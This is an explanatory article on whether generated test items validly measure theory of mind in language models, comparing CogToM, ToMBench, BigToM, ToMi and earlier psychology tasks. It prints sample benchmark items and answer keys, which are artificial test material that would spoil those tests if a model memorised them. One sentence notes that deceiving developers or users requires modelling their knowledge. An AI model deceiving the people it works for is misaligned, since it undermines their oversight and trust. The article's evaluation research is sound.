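# Validity of generated test items for measuring social reasoning in AI

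## What is being measured, and what makes an item valid?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists later tested children and psychiatric patients for it, usually with very short stories followed by a question. Researchers have recently given the same kinds of stories to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

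An item is a story with its question and any answer options. The psychologists' tests often contain only ten or so items, so builders of tests for AI tend to take a handful of human-written items as seeds and use a language model or a program to generate a hundred or more on the same pattern. These form an item family, whose validity depends on whether it still measures what the psychologists wrote the seeds to measure.

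The best-studied kind of item involves a false belief. In one story used in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a bag is full of popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and doesn't look inside. The reader must predict what she will tell a friend she has found. To answer correctly that she will say chocolate, the reader has to distinguish what is in the bag from what Sam believes is in it.

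Other items concern what people want and mean. An intention item asks what a character meant to do, or why the character acted. For example, Marta, carrying a full tray in both hands, bumps the kitchen door twice with her hip and looks at Jonas, who is standing next to it. What was she trying to do? An action prediction item asks what a character will do next, given what the character wants or believes. At a market stall, Omar smells one melon and smiles, then smells another and pulls a face. Which one will he buy? A hinting item asks what a speaker means by an indirect remark. It is nearly midnight, Dev is still on Anna's sofa, and Anna mentions that her train leaves at six, meaning that she would like Dev to go home.

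These types overlap. A hint, for example, is an intention put into words. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a large benchmark, or standard test set for models, written partly by a language model. It classifies both hinting and action prediction under intention.

Researchers measure social reasoning in AI partly because a virtual assistant, or a self-driving car near pedestrians, works better and more safely if it can anticipate what people intend. Social reasoning also matters to safety evaluators because deceiving a developer or a user requires some understanding of what that person knows. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) proposes adding theory-of-mind tests to safety evaluation for this reason.

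### Two human originals

The hinting task comes from psychiatry. Corcoran, Mercer and Frith (1995), in *Schizophrenia, symptomatology and social inference*, devised it to test whether certain psychotic symptoms reflect difficulty appreciating other people's mental states. Some patients with schizophrenia did have trouble with the task, and this was associated with particular symptoms.

An examiner reads out ten short passages, each an exchange between two characters that ends with one of them dropping a hint. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, reprints a passage in which Rebecca's birthday is coming up and she tells her father that she loves animals, especially dogs. The participant says in their own words what Rebecca means and what she wants her father to do. A correct answer scores two points. If the answer is wrong, the examiner gives a second, plainer hint, and a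 correct answer then scores one. Total scores range from 0 to 20.

The scoring has not been fully settled. *Measuring mentalizing*, which compares scoring methods for the task, reports that the original criteria gave full marks to a wide range of answers and that a later project wrote stricter ones. If a participant says that Rebecca "wants something to do with dogs", choosing whether to give two points, one or none means deciding what the task measures. *What Do You Have in Mind?* also notes that many participants get a perfect score. This is fine for detecting a difficulty, but it leaves little room for ranking people or models that have none.

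The hinting task changed again when researchers gave it to language models. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, kept the free answers but dropped the follow-up questioning, marked every response right or wrong, and added six new items to Corcoran's ten. A correct response had to identify both what the remark meant and what action it was meant to bring about. Multiple-choice versions differ even more from the original. Someone who would never have thought of the puppy may still recognise it in a list of four options, so a multiple-choice hinting item probably tests less than Corcoran's did, and certainly tests something a little different.

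The original study behind one action prediction task differs even more from the task, because its participants were infants who could not talk. *Infants' ability to connect gaze and emotional expression to intentional action* (Phillips, Wellman and Spelke, 2002) tested whether infants expect people to reach for the thing they have just looked at with pleasure. A woman sat behind two toy kittens that differed only in colour. She looked joyfully at one and spoke about it in a pleased voice. A screen closed for two seconds, and when it opened she was holding that kitten. The experimenters repeated this until the infant lost interest, defined as looking time falling to half its initial level, or for at most ten rounds.

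In the consistent version of the test that followed, the woman looked happily at the second kitten and ended up holding it. In the inconsistent version, she looked happily at the first kitten but ended up holding the second. Both versions ended with the same picture of her holding the second kitten, so any difference in how long infants looked at it had to come from what they had seen her do before the screen closed. Twelve-month-olds looked longer in the inconsistent version (7.6 seconds against 6.2), and 12 of the 16 showed this preference individually. Eight-month-olds looked about equally long in both (7.8 against 8.0).

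The infants might have produced this result by learning a rule during the experiment, since they had just watched the woman pick up what she looked at six to ten times in a row. Phillips and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which a control group first watched the reverse rule, with the woman always looking at one kitten and then holding the other. If infants were only learning the pattern they were shown, this group should have looked longer when the woman took the kitten she had looked at. They looked about equally at both outcomes (5.8 seconds at the mismatch, 6.1 at the match), while a new group trained on the ordinary rule again looked longer at the mismatch. The groups were small, 16 infants each, and the replication only just reached significance. But the design is worth studying for anyone who writes test items for AI, because the experimenters identified a simpler explanation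 and built a condition in which it predicted a different outcome.

Tong and colleagues cite this study as the basis of an action prediction task in which the model reads a situation, infers the protagonist's intention and chooses the next action. The principle also applies to text, but the infants had to notice cues from gaze, face and voice for themselves, whereas a written story has to describe those cues and may give the answer away by doing so.

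### Why a few items were not enough

Small sets of items like these worked well enough for psychologists, partly because they were comparing groups of people. A test of a single language model has no group, so the result depends entirely on the items. On a ten-item test, each answer moves the score by ten percentage points, and a model that would get 80% of all conceivable hinting items right has about a one-in-nine chance of a perfect score.

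The other problem is that language models learn from huge collections of text, and the classic stories have appeared in textbooks, papers and web pages for decades. A model that completes a famous story correctly may be recalling it. Both problems are reasons to use more items, and new ones.

The historical case is Kosinski's set of forty false-belief tasks, written in August 2021 by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. The models Kosinski tested were trained on data collected before September 2021. Half the tasks involved a container with unexpected contents, and the rest involved an object that is moved while its owner is away. The first version of Kosinski's paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (March 2023), reports that GPT-3's davinci-001 (May 2020) solved about 40% of the tasks and davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 70%. *A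 Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives Kosinski's figure for davinci-003 (November 2022) as 93%, the level of a nine-year-old.

The new stories prevented models from relying on recall of the old ones, but they didn't rule out shortcuts, and critics soon found some. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small variations could make the models fail. After Kosinski revised the tasks twice during 2023, each came with three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn bag task, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. All four stories then appeared again with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories had two prompts, one about the actual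 contents and one about Sam's belief, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task.

A model that repeats the label whenever the prompt concerns Sam's belief passes the false-belief story and the correctly labelled bag, but fails the controls in which Sam looks inside or hears from her cousin. It gets half the belief prompts right and solves no task. A model that chose between the two words at random each time would solve about one task in 65,000.

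Under these rules, davinci-003 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, which matches six-year-olds in earlier studies. Davinci-003's score fell from 93% to 20% after Kosinski both edited the stories and made the criterion far stricter, so the fall can't be attributed to either change alone. Even so, the lower score makes it hard to treat the 93% as a measure of theory of mind. All these models are long out of date, but the lesson about items is still relevant. Forty new stories without controls supported a conclusion that largely failed to hold, at least for davinci-003, when tested on 640 prompts with controls.

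The 75% result also did not settle what ChatGPT-4 was doing. In their reply to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend following animal research, where investigators rule out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, one by one and build a case from several lines of evidence. They think Kosinski made a start on this but should go further.

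### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or the ability to understand hints. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct. The modern idea comes from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who had personality tests in mind. Validity in this sense applies to a particular interpretation of a score, so a model's score on the same forty stories might be good evidence that it can follow a plot but poor evidence that it reasons about minds.

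A test can miss part of the ability it is meant to measure. Li and colleagues report that Riemer and co-authors distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting behaviour from stated beliefs, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to an actual partner. Strong performance on the first did not guarantee strong performance on the second. A family of hinting items in which every hint is a request for help has the same defect on a smaller scale, because people also hint that they are bored or offended, or that the answer is no.

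A test can also reward something other than the ability it is meant to measure. In the item about Omar's melons, for example, a model needs no idea of what Omar wants if it has learned to pick the object mentioned nearest to a happy word. Aoshima and Akiyama require that low-level abilities, such as attention to whatever stands out or learned association, not be enough to solve a task. That standard is demanding, and an author who has just written an item is badly placed to judge whether the item meets it.

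Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a score means what its users take it to mean.

Content evidence comes from examining whether the items cover the ability in reasonable proportion without testing something else. Expert reading can settle much of this. For a generated family of items, the experts need to read the whole set, because a hundred items may each be acceptable and still all be versions of the same item.

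**Answering process.** A correct answer is better evidence if the model reached it through the kind of reasoning the item is meant to measure. With people, researchers can ask for reasons or time the responses. With open models, they can also examine the internal computation. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They found a group of attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that tracks whether a representation no longer matches the current state of the world. The same signature appeared when the story was about an outdated photograph rather than anyone's beliefs. So at least part of what produces correct answers to false-belief items in this model is not specific to reasoning about minds, though Sahin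 and colleagues leave room for additional computation that is specific to beliefs.

**Internal structure.** If the items in a family measure one ability, they should hang together, and models that do well on some should tend to do well on the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) works with the simplest formal version of this idea, the latent factor model. In its usual form, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

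x_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij

where θ_i is the model's unobserved ability, λ_j is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and ε_ij is everything peculiar to the test, plus noise. If the scores are standardised and the ε terms are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. Tests with λ of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. The independence assumption is where generated items get into difficulty. Items from one template, or from one language model with its own habits of phrasing, share more than the ability, and a quirk that runs through all of them will make the family look admirably consistent.

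**Relations to other measures.** Scores on a hinting test should agree with scores on other hinting tests (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on unrelated tests, such as arithmetic (discriminant validity). Of the validity checks, this one is the most likely to expose a quirk that the generated items share, provided the other test comes from a different source. The original human tests also look weakest on this check. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, point to studies in which the false-belief task shows limited convergent and predictive validity even in humans. This weakens the case for citing a psychological source as evidence that generated items are valid. A generated copy can't inherit validity that the original lacks, and any evidence for the original's validity comes from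 studies of people.

Most benchmarks for language models offer little evidence that they meet these standards. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. About 78% included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% included any evidence of construct validity, even counting fairly modest arguments for the choice of task. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected 0.52, where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release outside conferences.

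Bean and colleagues report that 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed used synthetic examples to increase their size. Their eight recommendations are to define the phenomenon, measure only that, sample items that represent the whole task, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the claim to validity. For automatically generated sets, they add that someone should verify the quality and relevance of every item. They also warn that synthetic examples can make a benchmark bigger without making it more representative, and that a small, well-designed set can have higher construct validity than a large one.

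## How does a language model turn a few written items into a hundred?

CogToM, a benchmark that Tong and colleagues released in January 2026, is a useful case to follow in detail because they printed one of their prompts, an example from every task, and an account of two tasks where generation failed. It has 46 tasks and 8,513 questions in Chinese and English. The questions come in groups, each with a scene of a few sentences and one to five questions about it. Each question has one correct option and three distractors, some of which are meant to closely resemble the correct answer. Within a task, the number of questions per group and the form of each question stay the same, so groups differ mainly in their scenes.

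### The six stages

The team began each task with a single group of items, which they made by rewriting material from a psychological test as a short scene and adding multiple-choice questions. In the second stage they wrote more groups by hand, until they had five to ten, and wrote a specification of what the task's items must have in common. The language model therefore worked from the team's interpretation of the test, and any change of meaning they introduced could carry over into all later items.

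In the third stage, the team turned the examples and the specification into a structured prompt, partly by testing drafts on language models. They gave the prompt to GPT-5.1, OpenAI's model from late 2025, which produced 75 to 150 groups per task, about fifteen for each group written by people. The model wrote the scenes, the questions, all four options and a proposed answer key. A team member checked the format and whether the scenes and questions met the specification.

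A second member then reviewed that check and judged whether the scenes were rich enough. If a batch was poor, the team rewrote the prompt. Six core members took turns in these two roles.

In the fifth stage, 42 graduate students of philosophy and AI were each paid $30 to review the items. Two students independently chose an answer for each item and marked whether it had a quality problem. Their training included the prompt and example items with official explanations, so they knew the team's rules for each task when they answered.

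Finally, another reviewer revised or discarded the items that a student had flagged or answered differently from GPT-5.1, after consulting both students. After the team removed duplicates, 54 to 130 groups per task remained. Baidu's translation service turned the Chinese into English, and people checked the result.

Some errors still remained. In one printed English item, Xiaoming, who loves extreme sports, screams on a roller coaster while Xiaohong shuts her eyes. Both questions ask how Xiaoming feels, but the answer key gives "excitement" for one and "afraid" for the other. In the Chinese version, the second question is about Xiaohong. If the released English data contain the same error, a model that answers consistently can get only one of the two right.

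### What the prompt fixes and what it leaves open

The printed prompt is for an emotion task, but it gives a good idea of the method. In the task, one event affects two people differently, and the model being tested must work out how each feels. The prompt contains instructions, five example scenes with their questions and answer keys, and a final list of requirements. GPT-5.1 had to produce at least ten groups at a time. At ten per run, a family of 75 groups would take eight runs.

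Most of the prompt specifies format. Each scene must be one or two sentences long and phrased like the examples. Two questions follow, both in the form "How will [name] feel?", with the same four options, each an emotion word of two Chinese characters. One option is correct for the first person, another for the second, and the remaining two are irrelevant. Names must differ from those in the examples and from scene to scene.

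Sharing the options between the two questions is good design. In one example, Xiao Hong visits a friend when she should be helping her club prepare for an event. The friend is grateful and the club members are angry. Both emotions suit the scene, so a model can't answer correctly just by finding a word that fits it, and has to connect the emotion to the right person. The prompt requires shared options, so every generated group should have them.

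The prompt left the event, the setting, the relationship between the two people and the emotions to GPT-5.1. It also gave no instruction about difficulty, so GPT-5.1 in effect set that too. The printed version of the prompt doesn't include a list of scenes from earlier runs, which would have helped GPT-5.1 avoid repeating them. The team had to deal with repetition afterwards, by checking items for richness and removing duplicates.

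The prompt itself has faults. Its instructions set the share of scenes in which a third person causes the event at about half, but its closing requirements set it at more than 70%. One of the examples also has an odd answer key. A manager announces that Xiaoming has won a promotion that Xiao Li had long been looking forward to, and the printed answer for Xiao Li's mood is "expectant", although "jealous" is one of the options and the two people are supposed to have opposite feelings. A mistake in an example may affect every batch, not just one question, because GPT-5.1 used the examples as patterns for new items.

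Other teams have used much looser prompts. For *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) arranged an illustrated theory-of-mind test for children as 39 stories, most of which unfold over several turns with questions along the way. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro one story at a time. Their text prompt, only a few lines long, tells the model it is an expert at creating logic puzzles for second-grade children, names the ability to test, and requires a completely different scenario with the same arrangement of turns and pictures. After review, they had 591 stories with 1,976 questions.

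Although Gemini had so little guidance, the reviewers found only one story in the wrong category, a sarcastic remark in a set meant to contain no sarcasm. Gemini more often put feedback on an answer in the wrong turn. It also sometimes made a story too explicit by revealing information relevant to the correct answer. This fault is easy to miss because such a story can be coherent, fit its category and have the right answer key, yet leave the reader nothing to infer. In Chen, Jiang and colleagues' project, one expert corrected the text and two more then checked every story.

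### The intention families

Seven CogToM tasks, with 903 questions between them, are about intention.

| Task | Questions | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Failed action | 105 | What someone was trying to do, and another way to achieve it |
| Accomplice | 182 | The separate motives of two people who together cause a bad outcome |
| Harmful intention | 186 | Whether an intention and its outcome were equally harmful |
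| Action prediction | 107 | What someone will do next, given their intention |
| Hinting | 99 | What an indirect remark means |
| Persuasion | 110 | Why a speaker exaggerates or pretends to be weak |
| Figure of speech | 114 | What a speaker means by a metaphor or idiom |

The failed-action family goes back to Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 study, in which 18-month-olds re-enacted what an adult had been trying to do. In the printed example, Kazuha stands in front of some bamboo and swings a sword. The blade makes a piercing sound, narrowly misses the bamboo and scratches a passing white cat. Kazuha feels that he has not achieved his goal. The model must choose an action that would achieve it: cutting the bamboo with an axe, cracking a whip loudly, killing the cat with a kitchen knife, or performing a sword dance. The item is well made because the three distractors correspond to things that happened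 (the noise, the injury to the cat and the movement of the sword), while the correct answer involves a different tool and a result that never happened.

In the accomplice example, Nick is cleaning a school exhibition room and throws away James's painting because he thinks someone has abandoned it. Ella knows the painting is James's but keeps quiet because she doesn't want his paintings to be more popular than hers. One question is about Nick's intention and the other is about Ella's. The scene already states what Nick believed and what Ella wanted, so a careful reader has little to infer beyond matching each motive to the right person.

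The harmful-intention example has a stronger structure. A doctor asks Xiao Wang, who is on duty in a hospital, to add a "supplementary fluid" to a patient's infusion. The options differ in whether the fluid is harmless saline or an excess of insulin, and in whether the label marks it as an ordinary supplement or a fatal overdose. One question is in which version the harm Wang intended differs from the harm that resulted. The answer is the one in which he reads the fatal warning and adds the fluid anyway, but the patient is fine because it was only saline. The other question is in which version they match, and the answer is the one with a fatal warning and real insulin. A model that uses only the patient's outcome, or only the label, can't reliably answer both. The team chose its scenarios from a 2007 study of how theory of mind and moral judgement interact, but changed the questions so that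 the model has to compare intention with outcome and makes no moral judgement.

### From an infant's expectation to a friend's glance

The printed action prediction item is about three young people in a park. Zhiwei and Xiaolan are sitting on a bench with a travel guide, planning a short trip. They have not invited Mingda, but he is behind them, listening. Zhiwei notices him and glances at Xiaolan. She sees the glance, shakes her head and goes back to the guide.

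What will Zhiwei do after noticing Mingda? The options are that he will (A) ignore Mingda and go on discussing the trip with Xiaolan, (B) invite Mingda to join them, (C) suggest to Xiaolan that they find another place, to avoid discussing the trip with Mingda, or (D) tell Xiaolan about Mingda. The answer key gives C. According to the official explanation, Zhiwei's behaviour shows he doesn't want Mingda to hear the plan, and C would keep him from hearing it.

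A reader could reasonably hesitate between A and C. Xiaolan's shake of the head might mean "not here", "don't invite him" or "take no notice", and her return to the guide fits A rather well. The official explanation doesn't mention her response. Other items may have the same problem, since the two student annotators agreed on only about 77% of the questions in this family.

Tong and colleagues describe the task as a redesign based on their understanding of the infant study with the toy kittens. They kept the general idea of predicting an action from an intention, but little else. The woman in the infant study looked at the thing she wanted, whereas Zhiwei looks at Xiaolan to communicate with her about somebody else. To interpret his glance, a reader needs to know how friends consult each other silently, how people feel about eavesdroppers and how to deal with them politely. A twelve-month-old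 can pass the original task without any of this knowledge, and an adult who picks the "wrong" option for Zhiwei may have all of it.

The redesign also dropped the paired versions that served as a control in the infant study, and Zhiwei's scene has only one version. A second would be easy to write, with Xiaolan smiling and nodding towards Mingda so that the expected answer is B. A model would have had to use Xiaolan's response to get both versions right. Writing the pair would also have forced the author to decide what the shake of the head means.

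Very similar scenes appear elsewhere in CogToM under other labels. In an emotion regulation item, Xiaohong and Xiaofang exchange a look and a smile about Xiaomei, who is on a swing, and then walk towards her. The question is what Xiaomei will do to stay calm. In an item from the "ambiguous story" task, two football captains wink and smile at each other before choosing Taotao for their team, and the questions are why one of them smiled and how Taotao feels. A model that does well on all three tasks may do so partly because it handles stories about two friends and an outsider well.

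### From a free answer to four options

In the printed hinting item, Chen Wei is a college student from Guangdong. During a bird flu outbreak there, the supermarket outside the university sells large roast chickens at half price, less than ten yuan. He is delighted and buys one. At the checkout, the "auntie" (a polite Chinese term for a middle-aged woman) behind him asks whether he has heard any news lately.

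The question is what she really meant. She might (A) want his opinion on political news, (B) be making small talk to find out the latest news, (C) be hinting that it isn't safe to buy roast chicken during a bird flu epidemic, or (D) want to point out that the chicken is too cheap. The key is C. The official explanation is that C is the most reasonable choice because it refers to the bird flu spreading in Guangdong.

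This item is useful in one respect, because it broadens the family of items to cover more of the ways people use hints. In the passage from Corcoran's original task, Rebecca hints that she wants a puppy, whereas the auntie hints to warn a stranger.

But the format leaves out parts of Corcoran's task. Chen Wei's item has no plainer second hint and doesn't ask what the speaker wants the listener to do. More importantly, the only hard part of understanding the hint is connecting the auntie's remark to the chicken, and option C states that connection.

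The usual reason for this change is practical. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ToMBench* that experts can score free answers in a small test for children, but that doing so for a large benchmark costs too much and may introduce inconsistency and bias. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice may not fully capture theory of mind in open-ended conversation, and that turning visual tests into text makes them less like the original assessments.

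The cost of grading is now a weaker argument against free answers than it was in 2024. *CoMMET* keeps free answers and uses another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade them, after a comparison in which its judgements agreed closely with those of human experts. This may add grading errors, but the respondent still has to make the inference unaided. That seems a good trade for hinting, where making the connection is most of the task.

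### Items written by people

Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote the ToMBench items themselves. They avoided existing psychological items because those items were probably in models' training data. Psychologists trained the team, and each author then took responsibility for at least one task and wrote new stories that followed the definitions and examples in the psychological literature.

The ideas for these stories came mainly from social media, including Reddit, Twitter and the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Weibo. One source was a post asking people what kinds of hints they had understood from others. This is a sensible source for hinting items because the replies describe hints people say they noticed. In the printed example, Cao Sheng tastes the dinner his partner Wang Hong has cooked and asks whether it has been a long time since they bought salt. He means the food needs more salt. His remark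 is a complaint, so it too differs from Rebecca's request.

One author answered all the questions that another had written. They discussed any disagreements and revised the items, and a third author joined them if they still couldn't agree. Final agreement was 99.4% overall and 100% for hinting. These figures were measured after discussion, so they don't show how often two people would independently choose the same answer. The authors then translated the Chinese items with GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, without giving it the answers, and checked every translation by hand. The prompt allowed only the present tense, which makes some of the English rather strange. For example, Cao Sheng's remark becomes a question about whether "our home" does "not buy salt for a long time".

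ToMBench has 2,860 questions but only about twenty stories for some abilities, which the paper attributes to the difficulty and cost of writing by hand. It has 20 questions on predicting actions and 20 on completing failed actions. CogToM has 107 and 105, so generation increased both roughly fivefold. Generation brought no increase for hinting, where ToMBench has 103 questions and CogToM has 99. The case for generating hinting items therefore depends on other advantages, such as speed or novelty.

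The few human-written items for action prediction in ToMBench had already replaced gaze at an object with social scenes among adults before GPT-5.1 generated any items. In one of them, Dapeng, a television host, rarely gets the chance to eat out with his two colleagues. After a recording he hurries over to one of them as she is leaving, and the other comes over too. The question is what Dapeng wants to do, and one option is to invite them both to dinner. Chen, Wu and colleagues cite the same infant study for this ability.

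The two benchmarks also overlap directly. The scene with Nick, Ella and James's painting appears in ToMBench, where the questions are about moral emotions. A robot in an underwater city, a girl who wants to go to an amusement park, and a mother whose child takes her fish and chips without thanking her appear both in CogToM's printed examples and in ToMBench. Xiao Hong and her neglected club, from the prompt given to GPT-5.1, are in ToMBench too. Some of the material that CogToM presents as adapted from psychology had therefore already appeared in a benchmark for language models. Those scenes were public well before late 2025. The overlap matters when comparing results on the two benchmarks, because they are not wholly separate sets.

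### Two tasks that GPT-5.1 could not expand

GPT-5.1 expanded 44 of CogToM's 46 tasks. Reviewers rejected three batches in a row for the other two because defects were so widespread.

One task, scalar implicature, concerns how people estimate a quantity from partial information. In the printed example, Liu Qian has heard from a salesperson that almost a third of the 24 sweets in a box have a gummy filling. Chen Hao, a customer, looks at 12 of them and tells her that 2 are filled. The test-taker chooses how many of the 24 Liu Qian and Chen Hao will each think are filled, from the options 14, 7, 4 and 2.

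If *n* is the number of sweets in the box, *m* the number examined and *k* the number of those that are filled, the true number of filled sweets must lie between *k* and *k* + (*n* − *m*), here between 2 and 14. Chen Hao knows only his sample, so he should scale it up, which makes his key *nk*/*m* = 24 × 2/12 = 4. Liu Qian also knows about the "almost a third", so her key is 7, which is close to a third of 24 and within the possible range.

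The numbers have to satisfy several conditions at once. If Chen Hao had found 4 filled sweets, his estimate would be 8, almost the same as hers, and the item would no longer distinguish what the two people know. GPT-5.1 wrote suitable background stories, but its numbers were not satisfactory. The team kept more than 100 of its scenes. One expert reviewed each one and, where necessary, changed the quantities, options and keys that determine the answer. A second expert checked the results.

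The spatial construction task was harder to fix. In the example, four objects lie at the corners of a square table. From left to right, you see a pencil and a mouse in the near row, and a water bottle and an apple in the far row. The first question is what someone on the left side of the table sees. The answer, again from left to right, is the water bottle and the pencil in the near row, and the apple and the mouse in the far row. The other two questions cover the views from the right and from the opposite side. All three questions have the same four options, which are the views from the four sides, so a single error in rotating the table can spoil an option in all of them.

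Tong and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 was entirely unable to produce new groups with the same structure, so they used their five example groups as templates. GPT-5.1 only had to supply random names of objects, and a script substituted these for the original nouns. The finished task has 300 questions in 100 groups of three, an average of twenty groups per template. Replacing "pencil" with another noun throughout a group doesn't change which option is correct, so the team could keep the original answer keys, but all the groups made from one template pose the same spatial problem.

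## How can a program generate items whose answers are known?

The script for CogToM's spatial task swapped the nouns in a finished item. A program can also build the whole story from events with fixed consequences. The answer then follows from how the program put the story together, so nobody has to read the story to find it.

### Random stories and a record of beliefs

This method usually uses false-belief stories, in which someone moves an object while another character is away. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) tested models on questions that required keeping track of inconsistent states of the world. All the models failed, and they did even worse when the test stories contained random extra sentences. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) showed that models could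 solve existing benchmark tasks without theory of mind, because regularities in the data revealed the answers.

Suppose a fixed template always puts an object in one container, sends a character out of the room and then moves the object to a second container. The right answer to "Where will she look?" is always the first container mentioned, so a one-line program that picks this container would score 100%.

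In response, Le and colleagues built ToMi, a benchmark that varies its stories at random. The generator records what every character believes as it produces each story. Le and colleagues use this record to sort the stories into true belief, false belief, and second-order false belief, which is a mistaken belief about what someone else believes. The program rejects surplus stories until it has equal numbers of each type. The first-container rule now fails whenever the character saw the object move.

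Without this balancing, most of the stories would not test theory of mind, because random events seldom mislead anyone. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) sampled stories at random from ToMi's three kinds of action: entering a room, leaving it and moving an object to a container. Only 13% of the stories with two people and two movements of the object had even one question that required theory of mind, compared with 32% of those with four people and four movements. In every setting, fewer than 9% of the questions had an answer that differed from the real state of the world.

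ToMi's stories list events in order, with little connecting detail. In one, Carter and Abigail enter the porch, the potato is in the green suitcase, Abigail goes to the hall, and Carter moves the potato to the green envelope. The story also includes an irrelevant line about Oliver disliking the kitchen. According to the answer key, Abigail will look in the suitcase. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, object that such stories don't make clear who can see what. In this example, the reader has to assume that the suitcase is on the porch and that Abigail noticed the potato in it. They also object that ToMi covers only changes of location and makes heavy demands on memory.

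### One event, seen or unseen

Gandhi and colleagues built their benchmark, BigToM, on a causal template, which lists what happens in a story and what causes what. In the template, a person perceives something, forms a belief, and then acts on that belief and a desire. Between the belief and the action, a "causal event" changes the world, and the person either notices it or doesn't.

In the best-known example, Noor is a barista who wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk (the desire). She fills a pitcher with oat milk (the percept, meaning what she sees and does) and believes it contains oat milk (the belief). A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk while Noor is busy with something else (the causal event). In the next sentence, Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. If she sees it, she should believe the pitcher contains almond milk; otherwise, she should still believe it contains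 oat milk.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part of the template. It also wrote the questions, separate sets of answers for a person who notices the event and a person who doesn't, and a sentence about what the person would do in each case. The prompt contained three example stories and asked for three new ones at a time. A program, rather than GPT-4, assembled the finished items by selecting sentences from the completed template and joining them.

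Gandhi and colleagues generated 200 templates and took 25 items from each, which makes 5,000. The 25 conditions come from a few choices:

- The question can ask for a belief given what the person saw, an action given what the person saw, or a belief given what the person did.
- The person can be aware or unaware of the event.
- The story can state the person's initial belief or leave it out.
- The event can change the relevant object, or it can be an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play.

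These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditions. In the last condition, the only question is what the person believes before anything has changed.

The questions about actions, which Gandhi and colleagues call "forward action", are action prediction items. To answer one, a reader has to go through a belief that the story doesn't state. In probabilities, the inference is

P(a | p, d) = Σ_b P(a | d, b) P(b | p)

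where *a* is the action, *p* is what the person perceived, *d* is what the person wants and *b* is a possible belief. The symbol Σ_b means adding up over all the possible beliefs. P(b | p) is the probability that the person holds belief *b* after perceiving *p*, and P(a | d, b) is the probability that someone with that desire and belief would take the action. Gandhi and colleagues print the sum without the weight P(b | p), but the calculation needs it.

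An example with invented numbers shows why the weights are needed. Suppose Noor would use the milk in the pitcher with probability 0.95 if she believed it was oat milk and 0.10 if she believed it was almond milk. If she didn't see the swap, the probability that she still believes it is oat milk might be 0.90, so the chance that she uses it is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865. If she did see the swap, the probability that she believes it is oat milk might be 0.02, and the chance that she uses it falls to 0.117. Without the weights, the sum would be 1.05 whether or not she saw the swap, and a probability can't exceed 1.

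BigToM's program doesn't calculate any of these numbers. It uses the likely answer that GPT-4 wrote for an aware or an unaware person and treats it as certain. This is reasonable for forward questions, because the story states whether the person noticed the event. It is less safe for backward belief questions, in which the story describes the person's action but leaves out whether they noticed. For example, suppose Noor uses the milk and the question is whether she believes it is oat. With the numbers above, the probability that she does is 0.89 if she had an even chance of seeing the swap, but only 0.53 if she had a 90% chance. The right answer therefore depends on how noticeable the reader thinks the event was. Gandhi and colleagues tested 20 people, who got 82% of the backward questions right when the belief was true and 72% when it was false.

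The answer keys also depend on GPT-4's sentences forming a coherent story. In one printed item, Azola is expecting a parcel containing a book. The wind blows it off her doorstep, and a neighbour puts a different parcel there, containing a scarf. Azola then retrieves the original parcel. The question is whether she believes "the package" contains the book or the scarf, and the keyed answer is the scarf. That is correct only if "the package" means the one on the doorstep, but a reader could easily take it to mean the one she retrieved.

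Another item contains a mismatch between story and question, caused by the assembly. Naveen, a baker, sees that his oven is hot, listens to a street musician and starts baking. The question is whether he believes the oven is hot or has cooled down because of "the power outage". The story has no power outage because the program replaced that event with the musician but kept the original question.

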